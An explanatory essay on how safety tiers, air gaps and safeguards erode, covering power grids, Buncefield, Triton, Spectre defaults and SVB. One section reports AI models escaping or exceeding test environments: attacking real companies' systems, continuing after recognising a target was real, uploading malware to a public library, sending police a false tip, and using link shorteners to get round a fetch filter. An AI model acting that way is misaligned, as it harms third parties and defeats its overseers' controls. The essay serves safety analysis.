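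A review date also needs a consequence for missing it. The British government promised that a panel of experts would define tolerable nuclear risks by June 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that some of the definitions were more than 90 days late. For the electricity agent, the threshold could include a rule that the monitor and the engineer's approval stay in place until the review is done, which would give anyone who wants to remove them a reason to hold the review on time.

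## Keeping the highest tier separate with air gaps

Deployments above the written threshold need the strictest protection, but that protection achieves little if an attacker, or the AI system itself, can get round it through a less protected system on the same network. For example, an engineer may approve every large change the electricity agent makes, but an attacker could still reach the agent through an office printer that nobody has updated in years. The most drastic remedy is to disconnect the agent from any network it shares with less protected systems.

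### Four kinds of separation

A true air gap rules out radio links as well as cables, but people also use the term loosely for three weaker arrangements.

| Separation | What can cross | How it can fail | What work it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Traffic in either direction that matches a list of rules | A rule is too broad, or an attack hides in permitted traffic | Some online services, and the time it takes to maintain the rules |
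| One-way link | Data in one direction, because the hardware can't send anything back | Harmful data travels in the permitted direction, or someone adds a second cable | Remote control in the blocked direction, and confirmation that data arrived |
| Checked transfer point | Files that a person or program has inspected | The check misses something | Speed, and any file type that the check can't handle |
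| Air gap | Whatever people carry in or out | Someone carries in an infected drive or plugs in a modem | Live data, remote support and automatic updates |

A typical one-way link has a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The link's direction determines what it protects. An outward link lets a power station publish its readings without accepting commands. An inward link lets a secret network receive weather reports without leaking anything, but those reports could still contain malware.

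Almost every air-gapped system also needs a checked transfer point, because someone eventually has to bring in new software. The protection the air gap provides is then limited by how reliable that check is.

### What isolation costs

Governments isolate networks that hold secrets. The US military, for example, runs separate networks for secret and top-secret material and uses approved transfer systems to move data between these and less sensitive networks. Nuclear plants also isolate their controls. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance places a plant's most critical digital systems at the innermost of several levels and allows data to flow only outwards, so a reactor's safety systems may be behind a one-way link rather than a true air gap.

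Air-gapped systems get updates late. Most reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months. If a plant installs updates only during refuelling, a fix released at a random time waits 9 to 12 months on average. The delay is less dangerous than it would be on an office laptop because an attacker has to reach the system first, but one who does can exploit old flaws that haven't been patched.

If employees carry 40 files a day across the gap and spend ten minutes scanning, recording and copying each one, the work would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of one person's working day. The site also loses remote support, so the manufacturer's engineer has to travel to fix a problem that might have taken an hour to fix online.

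### High, medium and low impact on the power grid

A power grid can't rely on air gaps everywhere, because its operators have to balance supply and demand over huge distances from moment to moment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards instead sort control systems into tiers by how much their loss or misuse would harm the grid. In a draft revision, NERC (2021) calls the sorting rules "bright-line" criteria. An owner can apply them without estimating how likely an attack is, much as avionics developers rate a system by how severe its failure would be.

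| Level | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that balance or coordinate large regions | The medium duties, plus more frequent log reviews and a hands-on search for weaknesses at least every three years |
| Medium | Systems that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more at one power plant, major substations, many smaller control centres | Background checks, a defined network boundary, two-factor login for remote users, a check for new security updates every 35 days |
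| Low | The rest of the main grid | Staff reminders, locks, only necessary network connections, an incident plan, malware checks on visiting laptops and removable drives |

None of these levels requires an air gap. But medium-impact systems that no outside network can reach are exempt from several of the requirements, so owners have an incentive to disconnect them.

The 1,500-megawatt threshold is about one and a half times the output of a typical large reactor. NERC derived it from the reserve power that grid operators keep ready in case they suddenly lose a large source. The threshold is 300 megawatts for systems that automatically cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. NERC explains that these systems are "last ditch efforts" to save the grid, and that their threshold has stayed the same since the first version of the standards.

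At a power plant, the 1,500-megawatt rule applies only to a control system that could disrupt that much generation within 15 minutes. An owner can therefore get below the threshold by splitting the control system, without giving up any generation. Suppose a 2,000-megawatt plant runs all its units from one medium-impact control system. If the owner gives each half of the plant its own system, each controls 1,000 megawatts and both are low-impact. NERC has accepted this kind of division, provided the owner can show that no remaining connection links enough units to reach the threshold. The ratings of individual plants aren't public, so outsiders can't count how many owners have done this.

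Dividing the system can be an improvement, because a single failure no longer stops the whole plant. Whether it helps against an attacker depends on how similar the two halves are. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into the original system under the medium rules, and a 10% chance of breaking into each half under the low ones. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets both halves 1% of the time, so the division makes losing the whole plant less likely, though the chance of losing at least half of it rises from 2% to 19%. But if breaking into the first half gives the attacker more than a 20% chance of breaking into the second, the division makes losing the whole plant more likely. That chance could easily exceed 20% if the two halves have the same supplier, the same administrator and perhaps the same password.

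### Many small sites at once

The same problem arises across the grid. Thirty solar farms of 100 megawatts each total twice the 1,500-megawatt threshold, yet each farm's own controls are classed as low-impact. E&E News' *Grid monitor proposes cyber rules for ‘low impact’ assets* reports that NERC regulates such sites lightly because none of them poses much of a threat alone, so money and attention are better spent on higher-voltage systems.

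NERC's board ordered a review of this reasoning in early 2021, weeks after the discovery that hackers had hidden malware in software updates from SolarWinds, which supplied thousands of organisations. A team of cybersecurity and compliance experts considered what a coordinated attack on low-impact systems could do (NERC, 2023). NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) concluded that such an attack could threaten the wider grid even though the loss of any one site would not. It recommended checking the identity of remote users, protecting their passwords in transit and detecting malicious traffic. NERC then began strengthening the requirements for the low tier instead of moving thousands of sites into a higher one.

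That seems a sensible compromise, since full medium-level protection for every small site would be very expensive. It is also urgent, because the low-impact class is "rapidly becoming a larger part" of the grid, according to *Cyber Security* by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. This is probably due to the growth in wind, solar and battery sites.

According to Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on the same day in December 2025. They got in through network devices that were exposed to the internet and didn't require a second login factor. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity.

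AI deployments can be even more alike than solar farms. If a thousand small companies use the same model to manage their payments, one hidden instruction might work on all of them. A developer that rates each deployment separately would put them all in the ordinary tier.

### How air gaps fail

Some networks that are thought to be isolated are not. Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, testified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cybersecurity* (2011) hearing that the department had carried out hundreds of assessments at private companies and had never found a control network completely separate from the company's business network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases. The companies weren't a random sample and the figures are 15 years old, so we can't use them to estimate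 how many connections a typical plant has today. But an unlucky sample probably doesn't explain why hundreds of assessments found no exception.

One forgotten connection can undo the protection on all the others. In January 2003 a fast-spreading worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line into the company's network. The line bypassed the plant's firewall, which would have blocked the worm. Operators lost a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down and there was an analogue backup, so the public was never in danger. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier.

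People can carry malware into a network even if it has no forgotten connections. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, could spread on USB drives and was designed to change the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by that September, around 60% in Iran. It later traced the first infections to five organisations with operations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected suppliers and waited for somebody to carry the malware into the plant.

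Stuxnet was unusually sophisticated, but it crossed the air gap in a common way, on a USB drive. In 2021 the security company ESET compared 17 sets of malware, discovered over 15 years, that attackers had built to reach air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives. Academics have shown that computers can also leak data through sound, heat or radio noise, but ESET found no evidence that any of the 17 used these methods. The sample includes only detected malware, so it may miss the subtlest attacks, but an inspector with limited time should still check the USB ports first.

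People are often careless with USB drives. In 2016, researchers at the University of Illinois left 297 drives around a campus, with files that alerted them when opened. People took 98% of the drives and opened files on at least 45%, the first within six minutes. Nuclear engineers may be more careful than students looking for a drive's owner, and many air-gapped sites ban personal drives. But even at a site with 500 employees, one person ignoring the ban is enough to breach the air gap.

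Other control systems are directly on the internet. The search company Censys, which scans internet addresses and recognises the languages that industrial equipment uses, counted more than 145,000 exposed services in 2024. Many owners never meant to isolate this equipment, so the figure doesn't measure failed air gaps. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) also estimated that 15–25% of exposed industrial systems were honeypots, which are decoys that researchers use to study attackers. If that share applied to the Censys count, roughly 109,000 to 123,000 of the services would be real.

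### AI models on isolated networks

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a top-secret government cloud with no internet connection, after 18 months of work. The model could read intelligence files but couldn't learn from them or search the web. These limits keep secrets from leaking into the model or out through a search, but analysts can't use current information unless someone brings it in. They also get new models late. OpenAI released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, within a week of the report.

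An air gap also prevents the developer from monitoring the network for misuse. The agency that runs the network has to do that itself, which may suit an intelligence service better than a small ministry. If the developer improves a safeguard classifier, someone has to physically carry the new version in.

An AI developer might also isolate a model to prevent theft of its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should stop the most capable governments even when the theft is a top priority for them. For level 5, RAND recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

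The second idea is attractive because a model's weights are enormous and its answers are small:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ speed of the outgoing link

A research network that sends out only 10 kilobytes of text a second would take more than three years to leak one terabyte. A popular chatbot could not run under the same limit. If a million people each receive 300 bytes a second, the link must carry 300 megabytes a second, enough to copy the terabyte in under an hour. Limits on outgoing data therefore suit a small, strict tier much better than a public service.

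Researchers on an isolated network lose online documentation, outside software and easy collaboration with colleagues elsewhere. AI developers change their training code constantly, so isolation would probably slow them down much more than it slows a power station that has run the same controls for 20 years.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Tests that measure how dangerous a model is can also need isolation. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, they first had to exploit an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, whereas Anthropic's models didn't have to break out.

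After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude was supposed to find hidden information in a fictional company's network, in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither firm noticed.

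In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, so it attacked the real company's website. It continued even after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

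Telling Claude that it was offline made the error more dangerous, because Claude could assume that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model can still ignore that instruction, but the instruction doesn't become false if someone misconfigures a server.

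The open connection went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the six runs was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't detected anything. The first review also missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the company didn't find until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

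Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, which is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. Trying to load a public web page from inside each test environment would have taken far less work and could have revealed the open connection before Claude used it.

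Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had resumed them under stricter rules by the end of August. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. The company also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Earlier in the year, before it knew about the incidents, it had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This was part of a security drive that took about 150 product engineers away from other work and delayed most new features.

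### Suspending live internet access

Those rules were for cybersecurity tests. Other tests had internet access on purpose, because Anthropic wanted to see how well Claude did real tasks on real websites. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that nobody had intended:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
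- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool that fetches web pages

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

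Anthropic considered the impact minimal and much less serious than that of the earlier break-ins, but it still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs with incidents, so outsiders can't judge how common the behaviour was.

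The link shorteners show why a filter is weaker than an air gap. The tool was meant to limit what Claude could fetch, but Claude found an address that the filter treated differently. Without an internet connection, this workaround would have failed.

The suspension could leave Anthropic knowing less about how Claude behaves when a website refuses it something, a loss that doesn't appear in any benchmark. Anthropic can still test Claude on saved copies of websites, where a false tip harms nobody. But saved copies tend to leave out fees, access tokens and forms that reach a real person, which are the things Claude mishandled. Unless Anthropic builds these into the copies, customers will discover that behavior in real use instead.

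Full isolation is a better permanent rule for hacking tests than for web tests, because hacking tests can use fictional targets and a mistake in one can do serious damage. For ordinary web tasks, a list of approved sites and a monitor that can stop the run would preserve more of the test's value, once the monitor works.

### How an inspector would test the separation

When an owner says a system is isolated, they are usually describing the network diagram, so an inspector has to compare the diagram with the actual network.

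| What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The owner knows about every connection | Search the site for cables, modems, wireless devices and suppliers' equipment, and compare them with the drawing |
| Nothing leaves except by an approved route | From inside, try to contact a server that the inspector controls, using every kind of connection the system has |
| Nothing enters without a check | Present a harmless test file that the scanner should reject, on a drive that staff shouldn't accept |
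| Neither side can control the other | Look for accounts, backup systems and update servers that work on both |
| The system can do its job alone | Disconnect the approved links for a day, with the owner's agreement, and see what stops working |
| The separation survives changes | Repeat the connection test after maintenance, and before every evaluation of an AI model |

Update records are a good place to start checking an air gap. The inspector can choose ten recent software updates and ask how each one reached the system. If the system installed an update that nobody carried across the gap, the network diagram is missing a connection.

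The disconnection test is the least popular, but it matters because people will soon reconnect a system that can't work on its own. If engineers need a supplier's advice every day, giving them a checked transfer point would be safer than ordering an air gap and hoping they tolerate it.

Isolating an AI model requires one test that isolating a power station doesn't. Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic asks its outside testers to let the model look for a way out, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. A person supervises closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A more capable model may find a way out that its predecessor missed, so testers have to repeat the test with each new version.

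## How tiers erode and how to detect it

*Tier erosion* is a fall over time in the protection a tier gives, whether or not its written rule changes. For example, a network that passed its last inspection stops being isolated when an engineer plugs in a modem. The five common causes are skipped upkeep, bypasses left in place, relaxed default settings, raised thresholds, and people getting used to warning signs. Skipped upkeep and forgotten bypasses don't change the written rule, so nobody will find them by reading it. Relaxed defaults and raised thresholds are usually public decisions, and some are good.

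### Skipped upkeep

If a shutdown valve sticks at a random moment between two tests, it stays stuck for half the interval on average before anyone finds out. This gives a simple approximation:

average probability of failure ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a shutdown system has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average probability that the system fails when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band.

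| Time between tests | Average probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.0011 | SIL 2 |
| 1 year | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| 3 years | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| 5 years | 0.022 | SIL 1 |

This shutdown meets SIL 2 only if it is tested at least every 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. A plant that extends the test interval from one year to three therefore drops the shutdown a tier without changing the equipment, and the paperwork will still list it as SIL 2.

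The formula assumes that the test finds every failure. Suppose it finds only 80%, because it checks the sensor and the electronics but never closes the valve. The other 20% stay hidden until the plant replaces the equipment, say after 12 years. The probability with yearly tests is then 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.053, or 0.014, which is slightly higher than with a complete test every three years.

The failure rate can also change. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major hazard sites, describes a bad case at the fuel depot that exploded in December 2005. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in the 102 days after the tank returned to service, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the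 cause. Supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, staff had given up logging the regular faults.

Fourteen failures in 102 days is about 50 a year. The LOPA example for a fuel tank assumed the level controller would fail once in ten years, so this gauge was failing 500 times as often. A gauge that sticks while the tank is half empty may do no harm, but any risk calculation that used the ordinary figure was badly out of date. The gauge stuck for the last time at 3:05 on the morning of the explosion, while petrol was still flowing into the tank. The gauge's three high-level alarms all relied on its reading, so none sounded.

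An auditor could have found the problem by comparing the fault log with the contractor's call-outs. If the contractor has repaired a gauge far more often than the log suggests, the log is incomplete. The auditor can then redo the calculation with the actual test dates and failure counts instead of the ones in the design. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the depot's auditors checked whether systems existed but not whether anyone used them.

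The same arithmetic works for an AI safeguard, except that its failures come from attackers rather than wear. Suppose someone finds a new way past a classifier once a year on average, and the developer's testers look for such gaps every three months and close any they find. A gap that nobody at the company knows about is then open roughly 12% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 4%.

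### Bypasses left in place

Maintenance can also disable the equipment it is meant to keep working. Tank 912 had a second, independent switch near the top that should have closed the valves and sounded an alarm. To test it, a technician lifted a lever, checked that the alarm sounded, and padlocked the lever back in the horizontal position. But the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and technicians tested that version by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed a high-level switch, lowering the lever disabled the protection.

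Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to stop tampering, and they didn't fit it. After each test, they left the lever either in the lower position or free to fall into it, so the switch could pass its test and then fail to work when needed. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the tank's roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

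More frequent tests would not have fixed this. If each test has some chance of leaving the function disabled until the next one, that chance is added to the total:

average probability of failure ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2 + chance that a test leaves the function disabled

With the same failure rate as before and a 1 in 50 chance of a mistake, the probability of failure on demand is 0.024 with yearly tests and 0.020 with monthly tests, both of which are in the SIL 1 range.

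The padlock problem came from a misunderstanding, but depot staff had also knowingly run tanks without a working switch. They knew in early April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 had failed, and they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank went without a switch for at least nine months. Nine months in ten years is 7.5% of the time, which limits that switch's safety function to SIL 1 even if it works perfectly for the rest of the decade.

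An attacker can make a forgotten bypass much more dangerous. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton or HatMan to try to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon model, which has a physical key on the front. Engineers turn the key to "program" to change the controller's instructions and should turn it back afterwards. The US government's ICS-CERT advisory, *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, explains that the malware could deploy its payload only when the key was in the "program" position.

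A Schneider official told Automation World that the key was in program mode while the system was in operation. Another, in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, blamed a series of missteps by the plant, including a connection between the safety system and the company's wider network. As the manufacturer, Schneider has an obvious interest in stressing its customer's mistakes, but the advisory supports its account of how much depended on the key.

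If engineers need program mode for one day a month, a random fault has about a 3% chance of falling on that day. An attacker already inside the network can wait for that day. The share of time a bypass is open is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger from accidents, but it greatly understates the danger from attacks.

The fixes are cheap in both cases. After the explosion, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants with the Tricon to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in program mode, and to remove the key and lock it away. Such an alarm is better than a written procedure because it works even when someone forgets the procedure. According to an FBI notice, Schneider later changed the controller as well, but the FBI still told owners to assess and monitor their safety systems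 regularly.

For protections without a key or lever, a company can keep a list of every bypass, recording who owns it and when the protection will automatically turn back on. AI developers need such a list because they often turn safeguards off to test a model or serve a vetted customer. Every hour, they can also send the live system a harmless test request that the classifier should block. If an answer comes back, someone has left the classifier off.

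### Relaxed defaults

Most people never change a default setting, so whoever chooses the default decides for nearly everybody. In May 2018, Linux adopted a strict default (Cook, 2018, *x86/speculation*). Programs running under seccomp, a sandbox that limits which system calls they can make, would get protection against Speculative Store Bypass unless they opted out. They also got protection against a form of Spectre in which one program manipulates the branch predictions of another on the same processor core.

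Arcangeli (2020), in *PATCH 1/1 x86*, proposed protecting only the programs that ask for it. The argument had several parts:

- Researchers had since discovered another group of flaws, called MDS, which let a sandboxed program spy on whatever shared its core. The Spectre setting didn't stop this, so Arcangeli called it "window dressing". Turning off core sharing would stop it, but would also make the Spectre setting unnecessary.
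- The software that most needed protection from Speculative Store Bypass was OpenJDK, which runs Java programs. It didn't use seccomp, so the default never covered it, and its developers had declined to ask for the protection.
- Popular container tools had already opted out. The programs that still paid for the default were often those whose developers had taken the trouble to sandbox them.
- The default made virtual machines slower if a cloud company let them control these protections. Most companies therefore withheld the controls, and their customers lost a different and more useful Spectre protection.

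The last point means that a strict default can reduce security. Kernel developers accepted the change in late 2021, and it reached users with Linux 5.16. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'* refers to Arcangeli's reasons and adds that "enough time has passed" for owners to update their defences. Owners probably could have prepared by then, but this is not evidence that they did.

Cascardo (2022), an engineer at Ubuntu, which makes a popular version of Linux, objected in *NACK* to adding the change to Ubuntu's long-term versions before somebody had checked that the affected programs asked for the protection when they needed it. Two important programs were missing from the list. Developers of the privacy-focused system Whonix discussed the proposed change in *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed* and decided to keep their strictest setting for Speculative Store Bypass,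 accepting the loss of speed.

In 2025 Ubuntu relaxed another default by disabling the Spectre protections built into Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use Intel graphics chips for general calculations (McKee 2025, changelog in *intel-compute-runtime*). The expected performance gain was up to 20%, but only for programs that use the chip this way, so most games would run no faster.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said that the kernel already protected against Spectre and that users with modified kernels would see a warning. The bug report, quoted by Fudzilla, said that Intel's and Canonical's security teams had approved the change and that there were "no known exploits". Intel had already turned the protections off in the versions it published itself, according to Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations*. Security expert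 Bruce Schneier agreed with the tradeoff in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), because such attacks are hard to get working and attackers have much easier options. A commenter replied that this assumes researchers have already found the worst attacks.

Later that summer, the belief that these attacks were impractical suffered a serious blow. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, combined two flaws known since 2018 to steal data from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. One of the flaws, L1TF, lets a virtual machine read whatever is in its processor core's cache. Cloud companies couldn't afford to block it completely on older processors, so they emptied the cache before a virtual machine started to run and kept different customers off the same core. The attack got round this as follows:

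1. The attacker rents a virtual machine and asks the host for a routine service.
2. The request tricks the host's code into briefly loading data that it shouldn't touch. Developers had treated code of this kind as nearly harmless, because by itself it doesn't reveal the data.
3. The data is now in the core's cache, and the attacker, who is still running on the other half of the same core, reads it with L1TF.

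The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, so no customer was at risk. They recovered a web server's private key in 25 of 28 attempts on nearly idle machines, taking 14.2 hours on average, and in all ten attempts on busy machines. The same attack worked on Amazon's cloud but exposed nothing sensitive, because Amazon prevents the host from accessing customers' memory. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000 and introduced a deeper form of isolation.

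The attack used different flaws from the ones whose protections Linux and Ubuntu had relaxed, so it doesn't prove that either decision was wrong. But it weakens the argument that there were no known exploits. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks in several months, so the lack of known exploits may only mean that nobody could have seen one. The attack also supports sorting machines by their use. The researchers told SC Media, in *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*, that such flaws probably don't threaten ordinary users much but do threaten cloud providers, who rent the same hardware to strangers.

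A change of default is suspect when its supporters have measured the gain in speed but haven't listed who relies on the protection. Cascardo's objection is the right check, and developers have to raise it before the change. For example, an AI developer that makes a classifier optional should first find out which customers depend on it without knowing. Developers should also keep old attacks and rerun them together, since each flaw in the Google attack looked manageable alone.

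### Raised thresholds

Raising a threshold moves everything between the old and new levels into a laxer tier. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed created four categories and put banks like Silicon Valley Bank in the one with the lightest requirements.

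Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It took deposits from technology companies and lent to them, and it had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank.

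In its review that spring, the Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to SVB with those that would have applied without the changes:

| Requirement | Older rules | Rules in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | At least 100% | None until late 2023, then a reduced version |
| Stress test by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 |
| The bank's own capital stress tests | Twice a year | None |
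| Test of whether it could meet withdrawals | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Count against capital | Don't count if the bank opts out |

The liquidity coverage ratio divides the assets a bank could easily sell by the cash it would expect to lose in a bad month. SVB would have failed the full test, with a ratio of about 91% in December 2022, or $8 billion short, and 83% in February 2023, but it would have passed the reduced version with about 103% in both months.

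The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says the easing probably left SVB less resilient, though stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure." It puts the bank's managers first among the causes. They had failed internal tests and responded in part by changing the assumptions, which made the risks look smaller. Supervisors had also rated SVB as well managed when it was smaller, which made it harder for the new team that took over in 2021 to downgrade it. A bank that moves up a tier can therefore keep the good reputation it earned in the lower one.

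Russo (2023), in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, disputes that the older liquidity rule would have helped much. Russo was chief economist for the Republicans on a congressional committee. He calculates that SVB would have lost $142 billion in two days, while the older rule would have prepared it to lose about $71 billion in a month. To survive, SVB would have needed a ratio of about 200%, twice the requirement. The bank could also have reduced its foreign business to qualify for a gentler version of the older rule, and it might have met that version's requirement.

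This is a strong argument. Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, similarly notes that more deposits left SVB in one day than the rule had anticipated for a month. (On Russo's figures, that is true of the $100 billion expected on the second day but not of the withdrawals on the first.)

Russo's other argument is much weaker. He estimates that a 100% ratio would have reduced SVB's chance of running out of liquid assets by less than 1%. But in his stress scenario that chance starts at 0.7% and falls by 0.6 percentage points, so the rule removes most of the risk. He also models withdrawals as random changes with a normal distribution, which makes the run that happened practically impossible. His model is therefore of little use for working out how to prevent one.

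Both sides had a political interest in the answer, and neither can test how 2023 would have gone under different rules. The older rules would most likely have put pressure on the bank earlier, through public ratios and yearly tests, rather than given it enough cash to survive the run. No one knows whether its managers would have responded.

The Fed could have kept calculating the old ratio for the banks it had exempted. From January 2022, SVB sent the Fed the necessary data every month. The ratio was 99% at the end of March that year and 73% at the end of September, more than five months before the run. A falling result on an old test shows who has become riskier since the change, but it doesn't oblige anyone to restore the old threshold. An AI developer that raises a capability threshold could likewise keep running the old test on the models that no longer cross it. This would take few resources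 compared with the safeguards the developer no longer has to apply.

Rapid growth inside a tier is another warning sign, because the rules may lag behind it. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but because of long transition periods, its first Fed stress test wasn't due until three years later, and the bank failed before then. A deployment that triples in size should be re-rated immediately, with strict treatment until the new rating is complete.

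### Accepted anomalies

People can also get used to a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the Space Shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that an O-ring could lose more material and still seal, and kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, they revised what they considered normal.

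Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each decision looked reasonable because it was only slightly different from the one before. In 1985, after especially bad damage, NASA formally listed the problem as a reason not to launch, and then waived this restriction for every flight, including Challenger's last. (Contrary to Yudkowsky's account, some engineers had been worried about the O-rings for years, and several argued against the launch the night before.)

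The night before Challenger launched, the forecast was around freezing, and people discussed the effect of cold weather by looking only at the flights with O-ring damage. Some of those had been cold and some warm, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

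Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers try to save money and workers try to save effort. Both push work towards the limit of what is safe, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is. If a system has several protections, people can neglect one without any visible effect, because the others still work. Each group may then rely on a protection that another group has already neglected.

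Buncefield fits this well. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, so each fault made the depot depend more on the other device. Fuel throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. They kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them that a tank was nearly full. But Rasmussen's emphasis on money doesn't explain everything. The judge who sentenced the companies said that the prosecution hadn't made cost cutting a major part of its case, and that the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency. The supervisors themselves had resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay.

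Critics of such accounts say that drift looks obvious only to people who know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 by giving people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than those who weren't, and they couldn't ignore it when asked to. Sidney Dekker, who has written a book on "drift into failure", also warns investigators about hindsight, because they see the whole path to the accident, while the people involved saw many possible futures and a lot of information that turned out not to matter.

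The objection is fair. An investigator who reads NASA's files today will notice every memo about O-rings and skip thousands about other parts that never failed. But engineers still have to decide which anomalies matter, and they can do some of that without hindsight by writing down, before a test or launch, which result would make them stop. If that result occurs and they carry on anyway, they at least know they have changed the rule. NASA's repeated waivers were also a warning sign, and anyone could have counted them in 1985.

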